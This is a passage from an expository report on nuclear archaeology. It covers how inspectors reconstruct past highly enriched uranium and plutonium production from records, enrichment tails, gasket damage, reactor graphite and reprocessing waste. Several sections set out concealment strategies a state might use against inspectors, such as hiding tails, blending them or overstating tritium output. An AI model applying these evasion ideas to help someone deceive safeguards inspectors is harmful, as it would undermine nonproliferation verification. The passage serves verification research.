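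Neither the AEC nor Armscor had kept any account of the natural and depleted uranium metal that went to the weapons programme, some of it for experimental devices. They thought of it as ordinary metal, and its low price had led to poor records, as in other cases. The team measured the metal Armscor had returned and found that it agreed with the summary records, but had no record of how much Armscor had received to compare it with. The IAEA said only that there was no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for. This matters much less than a gap in the HEU would.

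### The LEU plant, the drums and the 2010 conclusion

The discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The IAEA had given it lower priority because the plant made only LEU. This was sensible, but by Cochran's figures the plant could do about twice as much enrichment work in a year as the pilot plant had done in its lifetime. Both plants were running from August 1988 until early 1990, and LEU from the semi-commercial plant would have been excellent feed for the pilot plant. The LEU balance therefore had some bearing on the HEU, although nothing suggests that South Africa used the LEU in this way.

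The IAEA planned to work on this during its regular inspections. The semi-commercial plant closed in March 1995 because its product cost too much. Kelley reports that the IAEA officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial report that year.

The waste took much longer. Thousands of drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, filled with depleted uranium, old filters and scrap of various enrichments. Inspectors wanted to sample the drums at random, but the one they picked might be hard to reach, at the end of the last row. Former inspectors in the PNNL transcript said there were also cobras and pythons among the drums.

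Albright reports that measuring the small amounts of HEU in these drums took years and added to the declared stock, though he estimates the additions were relatively small. Kelley says work on some of the HEU waste lasted until 2012. He regards it as an accounting problem, not a sign that the weapons programme might return. The agency had already stopped its special monitoring of the former weapons sites in 2004.

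South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002. In its safeguards statement for 2010, the IAEA for the first time included the country among the states for which it drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The Belfer Center notes that the agency reviews this conclusion every year. The conclusion does not certify a production total. When the agency first drew it for South Africa, 19 years after the initial report, some of the HEU waste had still not been properly measured, and the agency had lost most of its own day-to-day records of the 1993 visits.

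## Physical evidence at uranium enrichment plants

In South Africa, inspectors reconstructed HEU production mainly from operating logs and the people who had kept them. If a state has lost or forged its logs, inspectors must look for evidence in the plant and its waste. HEU production is harder to reconstruct than plutonium production because a reactor that makes plutonium also alters the isotopes in its own structure, while an enrichment plant only separates isotopes already in the feed.

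### The same tails from different products

Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, illustrates the problem with 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2 percent uranium-235. A plant could have discharged them while making 5.5 kg of HEU for weapons, 220 kg of LEU for power stations, or 640 kg of slightly enriched uranium, at 1 percent, for plutonium reactors. (The last figure seems to be a slip. By the mass balance, 640 kg is the yield from 1,000 kg of feed, and 1,000 kg of tails would go with about 1,770 kg of product.)

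The machinery doesn't settle whether a plant made HEU either. Enrichment plants pass uranium through a cascade, a chain of stages that typically each raise the share of uranium-235 slightly. Inspectors can count the stages to work out whether a plant could have made HEU. But an operator could convert a plant that makes a little HEU into one that makes a lot of LEU, or the reverse, and inspectors might not notice.

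### How the uranium-234 test works

Fetter's solution uses a third isotope, uranium-234, which makes up about 54 parts per million of natural uranium. How strongly a stage separates an isotope from uranium-238 depends on the difference in their masses, which is four units for uranium-234 and three for uranium-235. Each stage therefore separates uranium-234 about a third more strongly than uranium-235.

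Tails from HEU production contain less uranium-234 than tails from LEU production. If uranium had only two isotopes, an operator could arrange the cascade so that streams always had the same composition where they met, and the tails would be the same whatever the product. With three isotopes, streams that match in uranium-235 differ in uranium-234. The more enriching stages there are, the less uranium-234 flows back towards the tails, and HEU needs more of these stages than LEU does.

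To calculate the effect, let f₄, p₄ and w₄ be the fractions of uranium-234 in the feed, product and tails, and let Rf, Rp and Rw be the ratios of uranium-235 to uranium-238. F, P and W are again the masses of feed, product and tails. For an ideal gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the isotopes by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, two equations join the earlier balances for total uranium and uranium-235:

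f₄F = p₄P + w₄W

f₄F / Rf^(5/3) = p₄P / Rp^(5/3) + w₄W / Rw^(5/3)

The first is the mass balance for uranium-234. The second describes how an ideal cascade distributes the isotopes, and its exponent comes from the ratio of the mass differences (2 × 4/3 − 1 = 5/3). Centrifuges have nearly the same ratio.

Inspectors measure uranium-234 and uranium-235 in the tails and establish the composition of the feed. That leaves four unknowns: the product's content of each isotope, and the masses of feed and product per tonne of tails. A computer can find these by solving four equations. Inspectors then weigh the tails to calculate how many kilograms of product the plant made.

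The table gives Fetter's results for tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235, with the product masses recalculated from the mass balance.

| Uranium-235 in product | Product per 1,000 kg of tails | Uranium-234 in tails (parts per million) | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,770 kg | 8.27 | 242 |
| 3% | 223 kg | 7.19 | 278 |
| 4% | 155 kg | 7.02 | 285 |
| 20% | 26 kg | 6.52 | 307 |
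| 90% | 5.7 kg | 6.405 | 312 |

The ratio for weapon-grade HEU is 10 to 12 percent higher than for LEU enriched to 3 or 4 percent. A good mass spectrometer can measure these isotopes to within 0.1 percent, so this difference is easy to detect.

Telling one grade of HEU from another is much harder, because the ratio rises by less than 2 percent between 20 and 90 percent enrichment. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, calculates that even with measurements accurate to 0.1 percent, the estimated mass of 90 percent product would be uncertain by 13 percent. This difficulty matters less because the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in HEU, and the 26 kg and the 5.7 kg in the table each contain a little over 5 kg of it.

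### Uranium from different mines

The test assumes that inspectors know how much uranium-234 was in the feed, but Fetter notes that the amount can vary by more than 10 percent between ore samples. Uranium-238 decays into uranium-234 through thorium and protactinium, which water can carry out of the ore before they become uranium-234.

This natural variation can be as large as the difference the test is meant to detect. If the ore had 10 percent more uranium-234 than inspectors assumed, the tails from weapon-grade production would contain about 7.05 parts per million, almost exactly the level expected from making 4 percent LEU.

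Sharp simulated tails from the production of 4 percent and 93 percent enriched uranium, choosing the feed's uranium-234 content at random, and then tried to tell the two types apart. When he let the uranium-234 content vary from 50 to 59 parts per million, the range given by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, he misclassified about a quarter of each type. He made no mistakes when he used the narrower range of 51 to 54 parts per million, which a later study of ore from many mines had found. The test's usefulness for feed of unknown origin therefore depends heavily on which range is right.

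A sample of the original ore, unused feed or enriched product would largely remove the difficulty, as would evidence that the plant used the same feed for LEU and HEU. Fetter thinks small programmes are likely to have used the same feed for both, but this is not certain, since South Africa had more than 20 uranium mines when its pilot plant was running.

Sharp also suggests a check that doesn't depend on uranium-234. For the same amount of enrichment work, a plant making 4 percent LEU discharges about 28 percent more tails than one making 93 percent HEU. An inspector who knows the plant's capacity and how long it took to fill a container can use the weight of the tails to tell which product the plant was making. But if the capacity is uncertain by 10 percent, the inspector must know the filling rate to about 5 percent to limit false alarms to one in twenty.

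### Blended and missing tails

Operators can also obscure the evidence unintentionally. If a plant withdraws LEU partway along the cascade while making HEU at the end, the uranium-234 in its tails falls between the values expected for LEU and HEU production. Later mixing tails from different periods has the same effect. Inspectors can still check whether the tails fit the declared history, but other histories may fit equally well. They also need a representative sample from each container, which was difficult to get from South Africa's tails cylinders because the contents were layered.

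Recycled reactor fuel adds another isotope, uranium-236, to the feed. Inspectors can extend the equations to allow for this if they know the feed's composition.

A more serious limitation is that inspectors can test only the tails they are shown. Making one significant quantity of 90 percent HEU leaves about 5 tonnes of tails at 0.2 percent, and a large American storage cylinder holds about 14 tonnes. A state could therefore hide evidence that it had made enough HEU for a bomb by concealing less than one full cylinder of tails.

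Sharp argues that this would still be risky, because inspectors can date the remaining tails. They can measure thorium-230, which is also used to date HEU, and protactinium-231, which forms as uranium-235 decays. Both isotopes begin to build up in the tails when the tails leave the plant. In principle, measurements accurate to 0.1 percent could date 20-year-old tails to within about a week. If a year's tails were missing, the state could say that the plant had been idle, but it would have to falsify the electricity and feed records to match. If it claimed to have made LEU that year, it would have to explain where several tonnes of LEU had gone.

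Some deceptions would be harder to catch. A state could hide a small fraction of each year's tails, leaving no obvious gap. Sharp estimates that this could conceal about 5 kg of HEU a year at a plant the size of South Africa's, given a 10 percent uncertainty in the plant's capacity. A state could also mix two parts of tails from HEU production with one part of tails from making 1 percent uranium, which would give the same uranium-234 content as tails from making 4 percent LEU. Dating would not reveal the mixture if the two batches were about the same age. However, the state would need a suitable supply of tails that inspectors would not miss.

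Dating also needs a sample that contains both the uranium and its decay products. Sharp does not settle how to take such a sample from a cylinder, and says the technique needs further work.

These methods suit a small programme with one plant and most of its tails intact. In the United States, a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, made LEU that other plants enriched further into HEU. It often used uranium recovered from reactors. Operators later put more than half of the relevant Paducah tails back through the cascades to extract more uranium-235. Russia has also re-enriched tails, though Sharp could not establish the amount. By 2013 he had concluded that the tails could no longer be used to fully verify either country's production.

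### Radiation damage in the gaskets

Because of these problems, researchers have looked for evidence in the enrichment equipment. In *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, Philippe and Glaser (2014) examined the uranium particles that build up inside diffusion equipment. *A proof of principle nuclear forensics technique for determining ²³⁵U enrichment* describes a technique for finding traces in the steel of uranium storage cylinders.

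In *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), Connick, Hirst and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) propose testing plastic gaskets, the seals between pipes and machines. These can be made from PTFE, best known as Teflon, because it withstands corrosive uranium hexafluoride gas.

Uranium in the gas emits alpha particles, which penetrate only about 20 micrometres into the PTFE plastic. There they break its long molecules into shorter ones, which crystallise more readily. If a laboratory later melts the plastic and lets it cool, the plastic gives off more heat as it crystallises than undamaged PTFE would.

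Uranium-234 is also useful because it is far more radioactive than the other natural uranium isotopes. It makes up only about 1 percent of weapon-grade HEU but emits about 97 percent of the alpha particles. Since enrichment concentrates uranium-234 along with uranium-235, a gasket exposed to HEU receives a much higher dose than one exposed to LEU at the same gas pressure for the same time.

### What the experiments measured

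To imitate the alpha particles, the MIT team used an accelerator to fire helium ions at small discs of PTFE film. They irradiated 12 discs at each of four doses and kept 20 as controls. Then they melted the discs and measured the heat the discs released as they cooled.

The unirradiated plastic released 18.9 joules per gram. From the trend in the irradiated discs and a model of gas in a pipe 5 cm wide, the team estimated what a year's exposure would do:

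- 20.5 joules per gram for uranium enriched to 5 percent
- 22.9 for 20 percent
- 27.3 for 90 percent

The differences were statistically significant. Connick and colleagues say that the method could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth of HEU.

That sensitivity would be impressive, but it applies to the modelled plant. The damage depends on how much gas was next to the gasket and for how long, not directly on how many kilograms flowed past. If gas at the same pressure and enrichment flowed twice as fast, the plant might process twice as much uranium with the same damage. Inspectors would need to know the plant's layout and operating conditions to turn a dose into a production figure.

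Damage to a single gasket also cannot show whether a plant made a little HEU or a lot of LEU. In the team's model, a plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 percent enriched uranium as 90 percent enriched uranium to cause the same damage. That much LEU would be hard to overlook, and a gasket from another point in the cascade could help show which the plant had made.

The team also cut irradiated PTFE into slices about one micrometre thick and tested them one by one. The damage largely stopped at the expected depth of about 20 micrometres. Measuring damage at each depth could help inspectors detect faked samples, since an accelerator beam damages the plastic in a different pattern from gas, which emits particles in all directions. The undamaged plastic underneath also provides a control sample from the same gasket. But Connick (2022) acknowledges in *Assessing differential scanning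 calorimetry as a retrospective dosimetry method* that measuring such thin slices is less precise, and she calls the experiments proof of concept.

### What remains to be tested in real plants

Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2025) published the PTFE work in a journal, and the group has extended the idea to other plastics. *Uranium Enrichment Signatures of Fluorinated Epoxy* (Reinfurt, 2023) found a detectable change in a resin at doses equivalent to making about one significant quantity of HEU. This would help at plants that didn't use PTFE gaskets.

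Laboratory plastic is cleaner and better documented than a gasket from an old plant. The MIT team found that results varied even within one sheet of new PTFE, depending on where they cut the sample, so they took the discs for the main experiment from a narrow strip. Inspectors at an old plant would be unlikely to find a spare gasket from the same batch, though the undamaged plastic deeper in each gasket may partly substitute for one.

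*Using Irradiated Polymers to Forensically Reconstruct Uranium Enrichment* (Short, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists other unsolved problems, including uranium-bearing corrosion that builds up inside the equipment. These deposits could keep irradiating a gasket after the gas had gone, making past production look larger than it was. The researchers still have to establish how many measurements each plastic needs for a reliable result.

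Replacing gaskets during maintenance also removes evidence. A gasket fitted in 1985 contains no evidence of what the plant made in 1980, and a state that wanted to hide production could replace the gaskets before inspectors arrived. New gaskets throughout an old plant would look suspicious, but they would not show how much HEU was missing.

*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a 2024 review, says that methods for past enrichment exist only "to a limited extent" and that most proposals for forensic measurements need further validation. The PTFE method still needs such validation, through a trial on gaskets from a plant whose production is known.

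### The uncertainty about Russia

The largest gap in public knowledge of HEU concerns Russia. Connick and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, that world HEU production is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way. They equate this to about 5,000 nuclear weapons.

Estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) confirm that most of the uncertainty is about Russia's stockpile. SIPRI estimates that Russia has 672 tonnes of HEU in or available for weapons, plus or minus 120 tonnes. The margin is 6 tonnes for France, 3 for China and 1.5 for Pakistan. SIPRI gives no margin for the United States, which has published its production history.

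According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025, of which about 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them.

Outside estimates of Russia's HEU are uncertain by 120 tonnes, but the Russian government presumably knows much more. Publishing its production records would narrow the range, but other states would then want to check them, and re-enrichment has already destroyed some of the evidence in the tails. Physical evidence would also have to be accurate to better than 10 percent to reduce the uncertainty, because Diakov's figure of 12 tonnes for a one percent discrepancy implies that Russia and the Soviet Union produced about 1,200 tonnes of HEU.

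## Physical evidence in plutonium production reactors

A plutonium reactor alters the isotopes in its structure, so inspectors can sample the permanent parts of the core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made, even if the fuel is gone and the logs are unreliable.

### From heat to plutonium

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and about 2.4 neutrons. In Fetter's rough account, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, 0.4 are absorbed without splitting anything, and about one turns uranium-238 into plutonium. A reactor's plutonium output is therefore roughly proportional to its heat output. Fetter estimates about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day (the heat from running at one megawatt for a day), though 0.9 grams is a common working figure.

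Suppose a reactor ran at 100 megawatts for 200 full-power days a year over ten years:

100 × 200 × 10 = 200,000 megawatt-days

200,000 × 0.9 g = 180 kg

An inspector could calculate this total from the power records, but the state may have falsified them. If it claimed that the reactor had run at only 50 megawatts, it could declare 90 kg and hide the other 90 kg. Physical evidence should reveal an understatement that large. Fetter expected estimates from such evidence to have an uncertainty of about 10 percent, mainly because inspectors would not know exactly how the reactor was built and run. Here 10 percent is 18 kg, slightly more than two significant quantities, so inspectors could miss a smaller understatement.

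Inspectors estimate how much plutonium a reactor produced from isotopes in its structure. They measure the isotopes at a known point in the core and calculate the neutron fluence there, which is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. They then use a computer model of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium formed in the fuel nearby. They repeat this at other points to estimate the total for the whole core.

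### Why inspectors measure ratios

The method is most advanced for reactors that use graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes cores with as many as 2,000 fuel channels running through a stack of graphite blocks. The carbon in the blocks is a poor indicator of past production because neutrons make carbon-14 from nitrogen as well as from the carbon. Fetter calculates that eight parts per million of nitrogen would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite itself.

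Even purified graphite contains traces of other elements. Fetter proposed measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes that neutrons make from two of them, calcium and nickel. This is difficult because the amount of each isotope depends on how much of the original element was present as well as on the neutron fluence. Calcium ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million in different grades of graphite at Hanford, and impurity levels can vary within a single block.

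Researchers at PNNL avoided this problem by comparing two isotopes of the same element. Their technique is called the graphite isotope ratio method. Boron gives the simplest example. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11, and boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily. If R₀ is the natural ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, R the ratio today and Φ the fluence, then:

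R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here σ is the cross-section of boron-10, a measure of how readily it absorbs neutrons. For slow neutrons it is about 3.84 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If a laboratory measures a ratio of 0.05 instead of the natural 0.25:

Φ = ln(0.25 / 0.05) / (3.84 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre

The answer is the same whether the graphite started with 0.04 or 3 parts per million of boron. In a real reactor, σ also depends on the mix of neutron speeds, which is one reason inspectors need the computer model.

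### Choosing an element

By the same formula, half the boron-10 is gone at a fluence of 1.8 × 10²⁰, and only a thousandth is left at ten times that fluence. In a high-power reactor, boron-10 falls below measurable levels within a few years, so boron suits reactors that ran at low power or only briefly.

Titanium is better than boron for reactors that ran for decades. Titanium-48 absorbs neutrons almost 500 times less readily than boron-10, and when it absorbs one, it becomes titanium-49, which is scarce in nature. At a fluence of 10²², only about 8 percent of the titanium-48 has gone, but the titanium-49 has doubled. The ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49 falls from about 13.6 to 6.3, which is easy to measure.

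| Element | Isotopes compared | Useful fluence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 10 and 11 | Low | Boron-10 runs out |
| Lithium | 6 and 7 | Low to intermediate | Boron-10 turns into lithium-7 |
| Titanium | 48 and 49 | Intermediate to high | Calcium-48 has almost the same mass as titanium-48 |
| Uranium, and plutonium formed from it | Several pairs | Low to high | Contamination |

Uranium is attractive because a few parts per billion in the graphite can provide six isotope ratios, including those of the plutonium that forms from it. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*, tested the use of uranium by irradiating ten small graphite samples in a research reactor at the University of Missouri. In eight of them, the uranium ratios agreed well with a simple model of the reactor.

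The other two samples contained uranium that did not come from the original graphite. The team traced it to the building at Hanford where the graphite had been stored, near places where people handled uranium. Machining away the surface had not removed it. Contamination could be worse in an old production reactor, where leaking fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on the channel walls.

Measuring isotope ratios in several elements lets inspectors check each result against the others. It also makes cheating harder, because anyone who added material to the core to alter one ratio would have to make all the others match.

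### Taking and measuring the samples

Neutrons leak out at the edges of a core, so the flux there is only about a quarter of the flux at the centre. A sample is therefore of little use unless inspectors know where in the core it came from.

*Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at Trawsfynydd, a closed nuclear power station in Wales. In the summer of 2022, an American and British team lowered a cutting tool into four fuel channels of Reactor 1, between 12 and 20 metres below the working floor. The team had to know each sample's position to within 6 mm, so it first measured the height of every joint between the graphite bricks. It collected 48 samples in five weeks, half of them for an American estimate of the reactor's total energy output. The exercise showed that a trained team can collect the graphite quickly,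 even 30 years after shutdown, but it did not include a production estimate.

Chemists typically burn the graphite to ash, dissolve the ash and separate out the chosen element. They then put the element in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Leftover calcium-48 could easily be mistaken for titanium-48, which would make the titanium look less changed than it was and the estimate of plutonium too low. Natural titanium from the laboratory's own chemicals would have the same effect. In *An Approach to Separating Pu, U, and Ti from High-Purity Graphite*, Metzger, Manard and colleagues cut this stray titanium to between 0.1 and 1 nanogram per sample, compared with 4 to 20 nanograms in earlier work on rocks. They can also extract titanium, uranium and plutonium from the same piece of graphite, which helps when samples are hard to get.

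### From samples to the whole core

For each sample, analysts model one fuel channel and the graphite around it to relate the measured ratio to the grams of plutonium made per centimetre of fuel. At BEPO, an early British research reactor, the boron and uranium ratios both indicated about 0.16 grams per centimetre at the point tested. The corresponding fluence agreed with the published peak value for that core.

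Analysts then fit a smooth curve through the local results, average the fitted values and multiply by the total length of fuel. A few dozen well-placed samples can represent thousands of positions because the flux in graphite changes gradually, roughly following a cosine curve from the centre to the edge. In an example Gesh gives with invented data, each point had a random error of up to 10 percent, but the fitted curve came within 1 percent of the truth. Fitting does not remove an error that affects every point in the same way, such as a mistake in the model.

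The model also needs the fuel's burnup, the energy it released per tonne before the operator removed it. Fuel left in the reactor for longer yields less plutonium for the same fluence, because neutrons destroy some of the plutonium already there. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, calculate that an error of 100 megawatt-days per tonne can change the plutonium estimate by up to 2.2 percent. If the same sensitivity applied to the 180 kg reactor, a state that overstated burnup by 200 megawatt-days per tonne could hide about 8 kg, one significant quantity. The graphite alone would not reveal the overstatement, though the isotopes in the plutonium or the reprocessing waste might.

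### The Trawsfynydd test

The method has had one full-scale test against a known plutonium total. Between 1995 and 1997, a PNNL team applied it to Unit II at Trawsfynydd, a gas-cooled power reactor fuelled with natural uranium. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the core design, operating conditions and fuel history but withheld the plutonium total. According to the team's own report, *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, the researchers did not know that figure when they made their estimate.

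They took 90 samples and relied mainly on titanium. They estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kg. Wood and colleagues report that this estimate was within 0.3 percent of the operator's figure, a difference of roughly 11 kg.

This result is impressive, but it does not show that the method is accurate to 0.3 percent. If the standard error of 5.2 percent was right, a result that close would happen by luck about one time in twenty. The operator's figure came from reprocessing records, which also contain errors, and the IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent in a reprocessing plant's material balance. The graphite also contained so little titanium that the team needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias in the measurements. The result suggests only that the method worked at least as well as the team predicted in one test, at a reactor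 whose operator was telling the truth about everything it disclosed.

### What it could do for Russia

Wood and colleagues wanted to use the method in Russia, where they say all the weapons plutonium came from 13 graphite reactors. Published estimates of the total were uncertain by tens of tonnes. In 1995 Diakov published figures of 125 and 150 tonnes within weeks of each other, though he later stood by the lower one.

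For a single reactor, the calculated error was about 7 percent with some 30 samples and very little information about how the reactor had run. Good information would reduce this to 2.55 percent. Errors partly cancel when estimates are added, so if all 13 reactors had independent errors of 5 percent, the error in the total would be only 1.4 percent.

They acknowledged that the errors would not be completely independent, and their breakdown suggests that this is a serious problem. Of the 2.55 percent error, 2.4 comes from the nuclear data on how readily different isotopes absorb neutrons. Analysts would use the same data for every reactor, so data that made one estimate too high would probably make the other 12 too high as well. If that part of the error is fully shared, adding up 13 reactors reduces the total error only to about 2.4 percent. On 125 tonnes that is 3 tonnes, or 375 significant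 quantities, which would still be a great improvement on the existing estimates.

The graphite also indicates how much plutonium the reactors made, but not how much the reprocessing plants recovered. Judging from Hanford, recovery varied between about 95 and 99 percent, which adds another 1 or 2 percentage points of uncertainty that sampling the reactor can't remove.

Specialists from seven Russian institutes discussed the method with PNNL in Moscow in 2001, and some called the use of stable isotopes "an elegant solution". But Russia's production total was a state secret, so Wood and colleagues proposed that Russian institutes first test the method themselves, with American technical support but without risking disclosure of their production records.

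### Reactors without graphite

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon has a graphite core, but Israel, India and Pakistan have relied more on reactors moderated by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Because heavy water is a liquid, it can't preserve a record of the fluence at a fixed point, so inspectors have to use metal parts instead.

Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, suggest sampling the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. Fuel tubes run through it, so there is metal close to the fuel throughout the core. The calandria in research and production reactors is typically made of an aluminium alloy. A sample of old reactor-grade aluminium contained about 200 parts per million of titanium and 5,100 of iron, far more than the traces in graphite.

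Gasner and Glaser simulated NRX, a Canadian reactor that India copied for CIRUS, the source of the plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test. Neutron fluence in such reactors can be much higher than in graphite ones, so boron-10 soon disappears. Titanium, nickel, chlorine and calcium are more promising, although the data on how two of the key isotopes, chlorine-36 and calcium-41, absorb neutrons are poor.

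Another proposed method of estimating total plutonium production starts with several samples taken along one fuel channel, from which inspectors would calculate the channel's average fluence. They would then use a simulation of the whole core to predict the fluence in every other channel and the total plutonium produced. In the proposal's example, an average fluence of 4 × 10²² in one ring of channels implies that the reactor made 264 kg of plutonium. Sampling a second channel would give a separate estimate of the total.

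This approach needs fewer samples and may be easier to carry out. But it relies more on the simulation, which has to reproduce how the operator arranged the fuel over the years. If two channels gave different totals, inspectors would know something was wrong, but agreement could just mean both estimates shared the same modelling error. Gasner and Glaser had no field results and called for a full-scale test.

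PNNL has also tried using isotope ratios in light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. In *Determination of Light Water Reactor Fuel Burnup with the Isotope Ratio Method*, Gerlach, Mitchell and colleagues (2007) found that titanium isotope ratios in three irradiated samples had changed by much more than the measurement error and varied with the reported fluence. This result is encouraging but still far from an estimate of plutonium production.

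### Plutonium or tritium

Even a perfect fluence measurement does not show whether a reactor's neutrons made plutonium or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in many nuclear weapons. An operator can make tritium by replacing some of the uranium-238 in the reactor with lithium. The United States, Russia, France and Israel have made tritium in heavy-water reactors, and Britain and China in graphite ones. Fetter recognized the problem in 1993 and thought it virtually impossible to use the fluence to distinguish plutonium production from tritium production. Inspectors could check only whether the declared plutonium and tritium together were consistent with the number of neutrons.

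A state could hide plutonium production by overstating how much tritium its reactors made. One neutron makes either one atom of plutonium-239 or one of tritium, and the plutonium atom is about 80 times heavier, so overstating tritium production by only about 100 grams would be enough to hide 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors could not check an old claim by weighing the tritium, because half of it decays every 12.3 years and only about a tenth remains after 40 years.

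de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser (2018), in *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, propose a way to tell them apart. Plutonium and tritium production use different arrangements of fuel and targets, which changes the mix of neutron speeds. Hafnium and tungsten have isotopes that are especially sensitive to neutrons somewhat faster than the slow ones that do most of the work in a reactor. At the same fluence, their isotope ratios should therefore differ between the two kinds of production.

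Inspectors would first measure the fluence with an element that is almost unaffected by the difference, such as titanium. They would then calculate what the hafnium or tungsten ratio should be at that fluence if the state's declaration were true, and compare it with the measured ratio.

The researchers simulated this using two fuel designs from the American reactors at Savannah River. In one case, a state declared 300 days of tritium production at 2,400 megawatts but made 626 kg of plutonium instead. The hafnium ratio was 31 percent lower than expected. In another, the state declared 4,000 days of tritium production but spent 1,200 of them making 2.5 tonnes of plutonium. The tungsten ratio was 21 percent lower than expected.

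Those are very large deceptions. At the rate in the first case, the reactor would make 8 kg of plutonium in about four days. If the change in the ratio shrank in proportion, hiding four of the 300 days of plutonium production would lower the hafnium ratio by only about 0.4 percent. Errors in the reactor model could easily obscure a change that small.

A more basic difficulty is that the aluminium alloys typical of these reactors lack the traces of hafnium and tungsten that the check relies on. The zirconium alloys used in some reactors contain them, but inspectors would have to find a suitable part that had stayed in the core throughout and know exactly where it had sat. The researchers also suggest putting specially made metal tags in reactors, which would help with monitoring future production but not with verifying past production. To distinguish past plutonium production from past tritium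 production, inspectors still depend on records of what the operator put in the reactor.

### Replaced parts and dismantled cores

A part contains evidence only from its time in the reactor. Russian operators periodically replaced the graphite sleeves that lined their fuel channels, so a sleeve fitted late in a reactor's life would indicate far too little plutonium. Wood and colleagues consider this manageable, because the sleeves are only about a centimetre thick and inspectors can cut deeper into the original block. A replacement calandria would be a bigger problem, because the calandria is the main source of samples in a heavy-water reactor. NRX had a partial meltdown in 1952, the kind of accident that can force an operator to replace large parts of the core.

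Accidents can also alter the evidence in parts that stay in place. Several Russian reactors leaked cooling water into the graphite, which may have left new impurities there. These would have natural isotope ratios and make the fluence look too low. In some cases fuel melted into the graphite blocks. Inspectors could avoid the damaged areas if they knew which areas were affected.

The isotopes also show only the total amount of plutonium a reactor has made. They can't show whether the reactor made it before or after a particular date, unless someone took samples at the time. Gasner and Glaser note that inspectors could sample a working reactor during a shutdown, which would at least establish the total up to that point.

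Dismantling a core removes the blocks from their original positions, though their isotopes remain unchanged. With a fourfold difference in flux between the centre and the edge, a block from an unknown position could be consistent with very different production totals. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* warns that a reactor may no longer exist by the time inspectors want to sample it, or may have too little permanent structure to sample. Reprocessing waste may then be the best physical evidence left, because it can outlast both the reactor and the plant that separated the plutonium.

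## Evidence in reprocessing waste, and how to combine sources

Reprocessing used fuel leaves a liquid, called high-level waste, that contains nearly all the fission products and a little unrecovered plutonium. *Examining Reprocessing Waste to Help Estimate Past Plutonium Production* (Göttsche, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Tietze-Jaensch, 2017) proposed using this waste to check declarations, either alongside reactor samples or in place of them. *Inferring Reactor Parameters from Nuclear Waste with Bayesian Inference* (Jung and Göttsche, 2024) adds that a military programme will have reprocessed most of its fuel, so inspectors will find little of it to examine.

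### What the waste records

The isotopes in the waste form and decay in different ways, so the ratios between them depend on the fuel's burnup and on how long ago it left the reactor. Barium is an example, because two of its isotopes come from the decay of caesium. Fission produces caesium-137 directly, so the amount grows roughly in proportion to burnup. Caesium-134 forms when caesium-133, itself a fission product, absorbs a neutron, so the amount grows roughly with the square of burnup. Caesium-134 decays to barium-134 with a half-life of about two years, and caesium-137 decays to barium-137 with a half-life of 30 years.

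In old waste, a high ratio of barium-134 to barium-137 suggests high burnup. But the ratio falls as more caesium-137 decays, so a low ratio could mean either low burnup or older waste. Inspectors need at least one other ratio to tell which. The ratios also depend on the type of reactor, because the mix of neutron speeds differs between types.

Analysts prefer to compare isotopes of the same element because they behave almost identically in chemical processes. If some of the barium settles to the bottom of a tank, for example, its isotopes settle in the same proportion. Most such ratios should also stay the same when a plant solidifies the waste in molten glass at about 1,150 °C, a process that the European Nuclear Society describes. Barium ratios can still change, however, if the heat drives off caesium, because the glass then loses the barium-137 that would have formed from it later.

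### Why mixed waste is hard to read

Plants often put waste from many loads of fuel into the same tank. The European Nuclear Society's *Vitrification plant Karlsruhe* describes about 60 cubic metres of liquid waste left from the 208 tonnes of fuel that a German pilot plant reprocessed between 1971 and 1990. The liquid contained 16.5 kg of plutonium, about two significant quantities.

A simple example shows how mixing can mislead. Suppose the amount of one isotope grows in proportion to burnup, a second with its square and a third with its cube. A plant mixes the waste from equal amounts of fuel at burnups of 1 and 3 megawatt-days per kilogram:

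Second isotope to first: (1² + 3²) / (1 + 3) = 2.5

Third isotope to first: (1³ + 3³) / (1 + 3) = 7

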